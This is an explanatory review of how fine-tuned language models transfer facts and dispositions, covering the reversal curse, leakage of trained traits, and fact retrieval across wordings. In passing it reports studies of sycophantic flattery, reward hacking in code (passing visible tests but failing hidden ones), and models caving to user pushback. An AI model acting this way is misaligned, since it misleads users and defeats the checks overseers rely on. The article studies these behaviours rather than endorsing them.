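# Facts and Dispositions in Fine-Tuned Language Models: What Stays Tied to the Form of Training

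## What it means for a learned fact or trait to transfer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and most AI chatbots run on one. Developers first train the model at length on an enormous body of general text, then fine-tune it in shorter rounds on smaller sets of text chosen for a purpose. A company might fine-tune a model to teach it information, such as the company's product list, or a manner, such as brevity. The training texts cover only a small part of what users will later type, so the usefulness of fine-tuning depends heavily on transfer, which means success on a test that differs from the training texts in wording, order, task or setting.

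Since 2023, researchers have found that transfer is very uneven. Models fine-tuned on an invented fact have often failed to produce it when the question reversed the order of the training sentence, a failure called the reversal curse. Yet models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, have begun to behave badly in conversations unrelated to those examples. Do facts stay tied to their training context more than dispositions (general tendencies to behave a certain way) do, and if so, why?

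### Next-token prediction and fine-tuning

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a sentence it picks a probable token, adds it to the run and starts again. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a document and has to predict the continuation, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). An optimisation procedure compares the prediction with the token that really came next. It then slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers also called weights, so that the real token becomes more probable. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, the procedure tries to lower the sum

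loss = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second token after reading the first. Fine-tuning continues these adjustments on the chosen texts. For an assistant the texts are mostly dialogues, and developers often add reinforcement learning, which makes whole answers more probable when they earn a high score.

The training objective has no term for truth. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) notes that models learn to predict what people would write, so a model might have inferred something and still not produce it when prompted. A test of a fact therefore measures only what the model produces for a given prompt. The model also predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so a sentence that gives a director's name before a film's title trains it to produce the title from the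 name, but not the name from the title.

### In the prompt and in the weights

A model can draw on information in its prompt or in its parameters. Information in the prompt, such as text a user pastes in, is "in context". It leaves the parameters unchanged and is no longer available once the text is removed. Training can leave a trace of the same information in the parameters, where it is available in every later conversation. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) treats these as two kinds of learning, because a model may generalize differently from the same information depending on where it is stored.

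A model can do far better with facts in its prompt than with the same facts learned through fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 3,600 short training examples about invented celebrities. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, was either fine-tuned on the examples or given all of them in its prompt. The test supplied a celebrity's description and checked which of four names the model gave the highest probability, for celebrities whose names had always come before their descriptions in training. With the examples in the prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, which is worse than guessing, because it gave higher probability to names it had seen as answers during training. The logic of the reversal is very unlikely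 to explain the failure, since the same model handled it easily with the examples in its prompt.

The gap was smaller in other tests by Lampinen and colleagues. One used an invented world of 110 categories of animals and objects, all with nonsense names, and fine-tuning alone gave some success on reversed relations. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that other sentences in the training set provided indirect evidence for these relations. For example, if the training set also includes the fact that eagles have wings, the model has another way to connect eagles with birds. Isolated facts may therefore be a harder test than related ones.

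Researchers use the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion through reasoning that appears neither in the prompt nor in its own written output. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) contrasts this with reasoning whose steps are written out.

### Facts and dispositions

Here, a fact is one answer to one question. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, write facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" becomes (Daphne Barrington, directed, *A Journey Through Time*). Both the person and the film are fictional and come from experiments by Berglund and colleagues, who had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions so that a model could not have learned them from earlier text. A fact is simple to score by checking whether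 the model writes exactly the right answer. A more sensitive check compares the probability of the right name with that of a random one, and can detect learning too weak to show in the output.

Measuring a disposition takes many prompts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use "propensities" to mean systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours, such as stereotyping, extraversion and sycophancy. They distinguish these from capabilities, of which more is always better, whereas either too much or too little caution can spoil a financial decision. Evaluators usually run a batch of prompts and report how often the behaviour appears, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that this rate depends on which situations the batch includes.

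Whether a trait transfers also depends on the instructions the model is given. *EigenBench* (2025) reports a test of five models, each under five instructions that ranged from neutral to "utilitarian" and "taoist". The instruction accounted for 79% of the variance in the models' value-alignment scores, and the model for 21%. The model's share suggests that some dispositions persist across prompts, though a few lines of instruction can outweigh them.

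Flattery, the example used here, is one part of sycophancy, which researchers define as excessive agreement with the user or flattery of the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) shows why the two parts need separate scores. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, a model can praise the user, confirm the wrong answer, or do both. The paper reports separate patterns of internal activity for praise and for false agreement, and strengthening one pattern hardly changed the other behaviour. A second language model can score praise alone. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes a scale for this, from 1 ("very critical") through 5 (neutral) to 9 ("very flattering"), applied to conversations on 30 tasks.

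Fact and disposition are harder to separate when the fact is about the model. A model could learn to recite "This assistant flatters its users", and it could also learn to act on it. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tests this step from statement to behavior with sentences such as "Pangolin answers in German", where Pangolin is an invented chatbot. The paper uses an analogy from philosophy to explain how this step can fail. Brad Pitt wakes with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He now knows the fact, but he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

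A model can also have a disposition and describe it badly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Predictions from a general description of the situation had almost no correlation with the measured rates (+0.04). Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, but the same models did about as well (+0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. So a model's account of its own flattery is poor evidence of how much it flatters, which has to be measured from its behaviour.

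### Six tests for a fact and for a trait

Suppose researchers fine-tune one model on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" and another on dialogues in which the assistant praises users for their poems. Every dialogue starts with the same system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's first message. The researchers could then run these tests on each model.

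| Change from training | The fact | The trait |
|---|---|---|
| None | Complete "Daphne Barrington is the director of …" | Answer a training request again, under the training system prompt |
| Wording | "Which film did Daphne Barrington direct?" | Comment on new poems, in response to requests phrased in other ways |
| Direction | "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" | No close counterpart; the nearest is to have the model describe its own habit |
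| Combination | "Who wrote the music for the film that Daphne Barrington directed?", when a separate document names the composer | Show the praise together with a second trained habit, such as one-sentence answers |
| Task | Draft a speech that introduces Daphne Barrington at a festival | Mark a user's essay or review a user's business plan |
| System prompt | The training sentence again, after an instruction to act as a travel agent | The training requests again, with no system prompt or an unrelated one |

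Failure on the other tests means little unless the model passes the one in the first row, since it may otherwise have learned nothing. Even if it passes, the reason for a later failure can be unclear. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a model that completes "The capital of X is" correctly for nearly every invented country in the test but never succeeds with the list entry "- Capital of X:". The model may have learned the capitals only weakly, or it may lack a way to retrieve them from a list. A second model received exactly the same training on the new capitals, but had earlier seen other countries' capitals in five different phrasings, none of them the list entry. It answered the list entry correctly in 97.7% of cases, which strongly supports the second explanation, at least for the small models in the experiment.

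A fact can also spread too far. A model that answers *A Journey Through Time* to every question about films would pass several tests in the table without having learned anything about Daphne Barrington. Cohen and colleagues guard against this by checking that a new fact leaves neighbouring facts unchanged. After a model learns that the musician Prince has a new sibling, for example, it should still name the same mother and the same other siblings. Flattery cannot spread too far in this way, because a general tendency is one that appears in response to unrelated requests.

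Facts and traits also have different baselines. Before fine-tuning, a model has practically no chance of naming an invented director, but most models already flatter a little, so the relevant measure for a trait is the increase over the model's original rate. Trait tests also sometimes measure a behaviour related to the trained one. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained models to praise users who had proposed a correct solution to a problem, then counted how often the models confirmed incorrect ones. Given what Vennemeyer and colleagues found about praise and agreement, these two behaviours are less closely related than they seem.

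### Training cues, leakage and narrowness

The fixed system prompt in the flattery example is a training cue, meaning context present in every training example of a fact or trait. If the model still flatters users when the cue is absent, the trait has leaked. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, measure leakage as the presence of an unwanted trait when the model is not explicitly prompted to show it. Their tests range from no system prompt to one describing an unrelated character. Leakage also happens in commercial products. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traces its chatbot's habit of using goblin metaphors to rewards given only under a "Nerdy" personality prompt.

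Zhao and colleagues put a number on how closely a behaviour keeps to its cue:

narrowness = score under the training cue − average score under other prompts

The average leaves out prompts that request the behaviour outright. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to mention goblins, always under the cue "You are a helpful assistant". It then did so in 56.0% of answers under that cue and 39.4% under other prompts, a narrowness of 16.6 points. For reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the rates were 69.0% and 69.5%. The narrowness was −0.5 points, so the cue made no practical difference. A value near zero means this only when both rates are high, because a model that learned nothing would also score zero.

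Narrowness can be calculated for facts by the same subtraction, using different wordings instead of different system prompts. The first model of Jang and colleagues produced 99.5% of the capitals in the trained wording and an average of 40.4% in seven other wordings, which gives a narrowness of 59 points. The result depends heavily on which wordings are included. Compared with the list entry alone, narrowness would be 99.5 points, and compared with "I know that the capital of X is" alone, it would be less than one. The 59 points for capitals can't be meaningfully compared with the 16.6 for goblins, because the capitals figure comes from changing the request and the goblins figure comes from changing the instructions that precede it.

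If facts do turn out to be more closely tied than traits to the form of training, the cause could be what the model learned before fine-tuning. Pre-training text contains many flatterers, and Marks and colleagues argue that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. On that view, fine-tuning for flattery makes the assistant more like a character the model can already play, while the model has to learn about an invented person such as Daphne Barrington from scratch. Another possible explanation is variety, since trait datasets tend to contain thousands of different requests, while an invented fact is often taught through a single sentence and its rewordings. If variety is the cause, facts taught through sufficiently varied documents should transfer about as well as traits do, and a trait taught through repetitive examples should stay tied to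 the form of those examples.

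## Fictional celebrities: facts learned in one direction

Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023, and Daphne Barrington comes from their main experiment. Because they invented all the celebrities in that experiment, they could control whether the name or the description came first in the training text.

### Three experiments

The celebrities fell into three groups of 30. In one group, every training sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of …". In another, the description came first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The remaining 30 people appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model examples of sentences that can be turned round. Each fact had 30 wordings in each order, which made 3,600 short documents in all. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020,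 on this set. They then asked about the people in the two one-way groups, using new wordings. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer this often:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to match word for word than a name.

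For the name-first group, where training put Barrington's name before her film, Berglund and colleagues also checked whether the description made the right name more probable than a random name from the training set. They tested twelve fine-tuned models, three of each size. None showed a significant difference, and in eleven the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one.

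In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues collected 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". They fine-tuned Llama-1 models on instructions that put either the question first ("Answer this question with this answer") or the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training set also included the question followed by its answer, so that the models could learn to follow such instructions. On the remaining 100 pairs, the models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when the instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% of the time when it had put the answer first. The few correct answers in the second case were probably luck, since a model that gives any trained answer on the right topic will occasionally be right.

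The evidence from real people is weaker. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, which it did 79% of the time, giving 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent's name, GPT-4 named the child in only 33% of these pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Because the list contains only parents that GPT-4 had already named, the fair comparison for the 33% is 100%. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, but the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming parents than children. Still, nobody outside the companies knows how often each order appeared in the training text, and Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from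 this experiment tentative.

The researchers also tried several ways to fix the failure. The training set already included many paraphrases and a group of people described in both orders, the two things they most expected to help. They tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3, as well as larger models and a second model family. When they enlarged the data to 40,000 documents, with 100 people per group and 100 wordings per fact, reverse accuracy stayed at 0.0%. Prompt tuning, which trains a short artificial addition to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, did not help either.

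Other researchers found the same pattern with different methods. A few days after Berglund and colleagues published, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported it in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's name. They then gave the models biographical details and asked for the name. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues repeated this test in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). A normally trained model recovered the full name in 0.0% of cases, even when it was given all six details and had practised exactly this kind of question on half of the people. Roger Grosse and colleagues, whose work Berglund and colleagues discuss, estimated how strongly individual training documents influence a model's answers. When a model was given A and had to produce B, documents that mentioned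 A before B had far more influence than documents with the opposite order. Their models had up to 52 billion parameters and had learned the facts in pre-training, so the asymmetry is not limited to fine-tuning.

### Why a training step leaves the reverse alone

Berglund and colleagues gave only a brief sketch of the cause. Training on "A is B" changes the weights to make B more probable after A. The sentence never requires the model to predict A from B, so the loss does not reward storing something about A alongside B, even though doing so would be sensible.

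A toy model shows how small the side effect on the reverse can be. It is an illustration with convenient numbers, and far simpler than a real language model. Give each name or description x two vectors, v_x for its role as a prompt and u_x for its role as a possible answer. A single matrix W connects the two roles, and it is the only part that training changes. The score, or logit, of answer y after prompt x is

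logit(y | x) = u_y · W v_x

The probability of y is exp(logit(y | x)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all possible answers. One step of gradient descent on A → B, with step size η, changes W by

ΔW = η (u_B − ū) v_Aᵀ

where ū is the average of all answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The ū term pushes down B's competitors. Without it, the step simply adds a multiple c of u_B v_Aᵀ, the outer product of the two vectors, which is a matrix containing every component of u_B multiplied by every component of v_A. The logits then change as follows:

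forward (A → B): c (u_B · u_B)(v_A · v_A)

reverse (B → A): c (u_A · u_B)(v_A · v_B)

If every vector has length 1, the forward change is c. If any two different vectors also have a cosine of 0.1, so that they point in nearly unrelated directions, the reverse change is c × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01c. Training that raises the forward logit by 5 multiplies exp(logit) by about 148 in the forward direction and by about 1.05 in the reverse.

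Even this 5% gives Barrington no advantage. After her description, the logit of any other name C also rises by c (u_C · u_B)(v_A · v_B), which is the same 0.01c. Probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so the right name is no more likely than a random one, as in the GPT-3 experiments.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved a stronger result for almost the same model. Their training set contains many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order, so the model has every chance to pick up the rule. With fixed random vectors of sufficiently high dimension, they show that with high probability

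L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

at every time t, where L is the training loss, L_rev is the loss on the unseen reverse, and ε can be as close to zero as one likes if the dimension is high enough. With ε = 0.01, for instance, the training loss could fall to a thousandth of its starting value while the reverse loss kept at least 93% of its own.

Zhu and colleagues also analysed a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the kind of network behind most language models. Under simplifying assumptions, such as weights that start at zero and names of a single token, the probability of a trained fact approaches 1. The probability of its reverse never rises above 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so the model does no better than guessing. To check this, they trained a 24-layer network on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. The network did no better than guessing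 on the missing order of those 60.

Zhu and colleagues consider two ways to avoid this. One is to restrict training to weights for which a training step on A → B also makes B → A more probable, but they consider this restriction extremely hard to find and implement, even for a single pair of relations. The other is a symmetric loss function, which would treat both orders alike, but a model trained with it on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John". Most sentences can't be reversed word for word, so a useful model has to learn which relations have an inverse and how to express it.

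### The same facts in the prompt

The argument about training steps doesn't apply to a fact in the prompt, which the model can use without any change to its weights. When Berglund and colleagues put each celebrity's sentence in GPT-3's prompt, along with three worked examples of reversal, even the smallest version correctly reversed at least 96.7% of the sentences. Lampinen and colleagues found the same contrast with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handled the reversals almost perfectly only when the celebrity dataset was in its prompt.

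The toy model also reproduces the fine-tuned Gemini's tendency to choose names that had been answers in training, which pushed Gemini's score below chance. Suppose training also includes a description D followed by the name C. This adds c u_C v_Dᵀ to W, which raises C's logit after Barrington's description by c (u_C · u_C)(v_D · v_B), or 0.1c, ten times the 0.01c that Barrington's name gained from her sentence. The toy model therefore ranks a name that has been the answer to any description above one that has never been an answer.

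The advantage of putting data in the prompt over fine-tuning varies with the material. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, Gemini answered much less accurately from the data in its prompt. They also tested a hundred comparisons between nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", by having the model choose between "less" and "more" in the reversed sentence. The prompt again worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. The margin was also smaller in their invented world of 110 categories, where related facts probably helped the fine-tuned model.

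The study's most practical result is a way to give fine-tuned models the flexibility they show when the data is in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write out what followed from the training texts and added these inferences to the training set. One version worked sentence by sentence, with instructions that included an example in which "trillips are taller than zax" leads to "zax are shorter than trillips". Another put the entire training set in the prompt and asked for the consequences of one document given all the others. On the celebrities, fine-tuning on the enlarged set brought Gemini close to its in-prompt accuracy. On the world of categories, this fine-tuning often did better than putting the data in the prompt.

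This closes much of the gap in accuracy, but the language model reverses the facts before fine-tuning, while they are in its prompt. Fine-tuning then stores sentences that already run the other way. That may be enough for a company that wants a model to learn its product list. The method requires extra computation before training, though, and its users must foresee which inferences will matter. Questions about categories for which the training set gave only the parent category remained hard, and neither the prompt nor the added inferences helped much with them.

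### Supplying the missing direction

Other remedies supply the reverse without using a language model. Reverse training, the method of Golovneva and colleagues, uses every training text twice, once as written and once backwards. The reversed text works like a second language, in which the model still predicts from left to right but the end of each sentence comes first. The best versions of the method keep names intact, so the sentence about Barrington would become "A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington", and the model would have to predict the name from the film.

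Training on reversed text works reliably only if names are kept intact. Golovneva and colleagues tested this with artificial facts about entities named with code words. The training data included every fact in one order and half of them in the other. Accuracy on the missing reversals was zero with normal training. Reversing the word order raised it to 95.8% for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names, probably because the model had learned the long names backwards and could not produce them in the normal order. Reversing the word order but keeping names whole gave 100% at every name length. Cutting the text into random chunks and reversing their order worked equally well, as long as the chunks could be as long as a name.

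The method also raised accuracy at recovering invented people's full names from 0.0% to 99.0% when the question gave all six biographical details. Given only the birth date, the model still scored about zero. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other details, so the model learns to predict it from the whole set rather than from any one of them. The gains on facts about real people were much smaller. A 1.4-billion-parameter model pre-trained with some reversed text named the celebrity child of a given parent on the first attempt in 3.6% of cases, compared with 0.9% for a normal model trained with the same amount of computation. With ten attempts, the figures were 10.4% and 3.9%.

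Changing the prediction task is another option. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) suggests that next-token prediction itself causes the problem, because it raises the probability of b given a without guaranteeing any increase in the probability of a given b. Masked training instead blanks out some of the words in a sentence, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. Sometimes the blank will be Barrington's name, which the model then has to predict from the film.

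Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested two forms of this. They trained BERT-Large, a masked model from 2018, in the usual way. They also fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model from 2025 that predicts the next token, on texts in which a copy of the sentence with blanks came before the full sentence. Most facts in the training sets appeared in both orders, and the test facts in one order only. (For the simplest dataset, made up of abstract symbols, they trained small networks from scratch.) Ordinary next-token training scored near zero throughout, so the curse had not disappeared with a newer model. Both forms of masking helped, but only if the blanks sometimes covered the source, meaning the part that came first in the original sentence:

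| Dataset | Masked model | Next-token model with blanked copies | Source never blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column matters most. The model still saw whole sentences with blanks and still filled in missing descriptions and relations, but when it never had to predict "Daphne Barrington", it never produced her name in answer to a reversed question. Seeing the text on both sides of a blank was therefore not enough by itself. The difference between BERT and Gemma in the other columns is weaker evidence, because the two models differ in size, age and design as well as in training.

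On the abstract symbols, hiding the source some of the time was enough to give the next-token model some success. But the masked model succeeded reliably only when the blanks sometimes covered the source and sometimes the target, the part that originally came second.

### One entry or two

A person who learns that Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* seems to hold one piece of knowledge that answers both questions. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the networks' internal activations to see whether a model that passes the reversed test has acquired something similar. They recorded these activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, just before the model supplied the missing name or description, and measured how far apart they were for a fact and its reverse. The distance was large, and in the masked model a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an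 unrelated fact.

Two distant points can still have a regular relation if the same shift always leads from a fact to its reverse. To test for this, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell shifts from a fact to its reverse apart from shifts between a fact and some other fact. In the next-token model with blanked copies, the classifier couldn't distinguish reversals from shifts to unrelated facts. In the masked model, it mainly confused reversals with shifts to other facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that both models store the two directions as separate entries.

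This evidence leaves room for doubt. The activations were recorded just before the answer, and a fact and its reverse have different answers, so some distance between their activations is expected even if the model uses the same stored knowledge for both. The comparison also averages over only 20 facts, and a linear classifier would miss a more complicated rule connecting the two directions. The 0% in the table is stronger evidence because it shows directly that the model did not learn one direction from being trained on the other.

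Research on masked diffusion models supports the same conclusion. *DiffER* (2026) notes that explanations of the reversal curse are based almost exclusively on models that write from left to right. Masked diffusion models instead start from a text of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in any order, and the curse is weaker in them. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that masking alone can't explain this. If the blank covers A in "A is B", the model learns to recover A from a B on its right. A reversed question puts B on the left, and the training task doesn't guarantee that the model can still recover A.

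Their explanation starts from a one-layer model, in which the word B contributes

α × Y_AB

to the logit of A. Y_AB measures how strongly B speaks for A, wherever the two words stand. The attention weight α measures how much the blank draws on B, and does depend on position. Training with A blanked out raises Y_AB, and a reversed question can use the same number as long as α is not too small. In small one-layer tests, masked diffusion models answered between 34% and 56% of reversed questions, while a next-token model answered none. The way the model encodes position made a large difference. For sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the stored content, and 99.8% with one that only adds a distance penalty to the attention score.

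In this analysis Y_AB and Y_BA are still two separate numbers. Masked training raises both because it masks each word in turn, whereas next-token training on "A is B" raises only the one that leads from A to B. This fits the idea that the two directions are separate entries, which a single sentence can fill if training involves predicting both. Jeon and colleagues saw a weaker form of the effect in LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model. As they fine-tuned it on facts in one order, the probability of the correct reversed answer rose steadily but stayed below that of the forward answer.

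### Learning the rule itself

Some networks do learn to reverse facts under ordinary next-token training. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained standard transformers on thousands of entities, many of them with facts in both orders, and tested whether they could reverse facts that had appeared in only one order. When each entity had a single symbol of its own, the networks' mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When the entities had two-token names that shared parts with other names, as people share first names and surnames, accuracy was 0.0%.

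This doesn't contradict the proofs by Zhu and colleagues, which hold the vectors fixed or treat the weight for each pair of tokens as a separate quantity, because Wang and Sun's networks could adjust their vectors over three million training steps. Wang and Sun attribute the failure with real names to two weaknesses. First, a network represents an entity differently when it reads the name than when it predicts it, much like v_x and u_x in the toy model. Second, similar names activate overlapping parts of the network, so learning about one person disturbs what the network has stored about another. A network designed to predict internal representations instead of words did much better, but its designers had to specify where in the network the entities were. Wang and Sun regard reversed text and masking as workarounds, since the two directions still don't form one piece of knowledge.

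Networks do seem able to learn a single piece of knowledge that works in both directions. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people. For half of the families they left out every "father" and "mother" fact, which the network could work out from facts such as "son" and "husband". The outcome depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls all weights towards zero during training and so discourages memorising each fact separately. Every network failed with little weight decay. With more, some reached nearly perfect accuracy, but others with the same setting and a different random start still failed.

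In a successful network, Kim and colleagues could describe each relation r by a matrix M_r, such that s · M_r o is close to 1 if the relation holds between s and o and close to 0 if it doesn't. Swapping the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" gave a matrix that worked for "wife". One matrix served both directions, which is the kind of shared storage that Coda-Forno and colleagues did not find. The result also shows that the condition Coda-Forno and colleagues proposed doesn't always hold, because no training sentence about the incomplete families had asked for a parent given the child. But these networks had about 200 million parameters and were trained only on family relations. Kim and colleagues also mention that ordinary models can sometimes pick the right answer from a list when they can't produce it, a sign that the reverse may be partly present in those models too.

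In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closest to getting a pre-trained model to learn the rule. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented married couples. Besides facts such as that Alice's husband is Bob, the training set contained two kinds of statement that add no information: that the name of Bob is Bob, and that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. Although the model was never trained to name the wife when given the husband's name, it did so correctly in about 50% of cases, compared with about zero after training on the plain facts alone.

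The added statements make Alice an answer, so the result agrees with Coda-Forno and colleagues that the model has to predict the source. But this is not sufficient. When Ma and colleagues used the simpler statement "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reversal, and in about 60% of cases it named Bob as his own wife. Accuracy with the successful version ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the weight decay, but it depended most on the length of the names. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names such as Catalina, and a first name and surname together usually take at least three tokens.

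## Capitals and biographies: facts learned in one wording

Even when a question follows the order of the training sentence, a model can fail to answer it because the wording is new. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, using the same kind of invented biographies as in their reversal test.

### One biography or five

Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Each biography had one sentence per detail, worded using about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger's biography, for example, starts with her birth on October 2, 1996, and has the phrase "had a professional role at Meta Platforms" near the end. After a model had learned the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" They then asked it the same kinds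 of questions about the other half, whose biographies it had also learned.

Accuracy depended on how many versions of each biography the model had seen:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, all in the same fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

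When the model was given the biographies again, it predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy, so poor memory can't explain its 9.7% score on the questions. A model more than five times larger, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, also failed on them.

### What the model ties an employer to

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the failure to the information the model can use to predict each detail. When the model predicts Forger's employer during training, the preceding text includes her name, birth date, birth city, university and field of study. The data allowed 67,200 birth dates and 200 birth cities, or over 13 million combinations for 100,000 people. Those two details nearly always identify one person, so the model can predict the employer without using the name. A question contains only the name. Birth dates were a partial exception, with 33% of answers correct, and they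 were the only detail that came straight after the name in the fixed order.

To test this explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a weighted sum of a network's activations. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, the probe was almost always correct even before the biography gave any details. When the input was only the person's name, the probe's accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on questions. Training on varied biographies apparently led the model to associate each detail with the person's name instead of with the details before it.

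From this, Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that fine-tuning often comes too late to make a fact retrievable. But their results also show that not every fact needs rewording. When the training set included questions about half of the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even though each person had only one biography. In another test, they added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy for people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

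*Hubble* (2025) reports a related result for a model with 8 billion parameters. Someone who knew only a person's name could extract personal details more accurately when the model had trained on paraphrased biographies instead of the original wording.

Pretrained models can also use facts they learned by rote. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on lines in which a meaningless symbol linked two names, such as Gene Finley and Cody Ross. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, fine-tuning on 50 of the 100 facts per relation in a single wording raised average accuracy across ten other wordings from 36% to 76%. For book authors, fine-tuning on one fact in one wording was enough to reach about 75%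 in new wordings. The models could also retrieve the facts in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

Two differences probably explain why fine-tuning worked here. Only the name and the symbol came before each answer, so the models had nothing else to associate with it. They had also learned during pre-training what a mother is and how people ask about one. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical version of this result for a minimal network. Fine-tuning on questions can enable the network to retrieve facts that are not in the fine-tuning data, provided the data covers enough of the sentence patterns in which the network first learned such facts. If the data covers too few of them, the network may store the facts but be unable to retrieve them.

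### Two models learn the same capitals

In these experiments, the wording could affect both how well a model stored a fact and how well it retrieved it. Jang and colleagues separated the two effects in their capitals experiment by training in two stages. In the first, one copy of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, learned the capitals of 1,000 invented countries from statements alone ("The capital of A is B."). Another copy learned the same capitals in five request forms, the paper's term for the wordings that elicit a fact: a statement, a key-value line ("Capital of A: B."), a question, a dialogue and a command. In the second stage, both copies trained on identical text about 1,000 new countries, which gave each capital about eleven times, always as a statement.

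The table shows how often each copy produced the right capital for 300 of the new countries, averaged over eight training runs:

| Request | First stage with statements only | First stage with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
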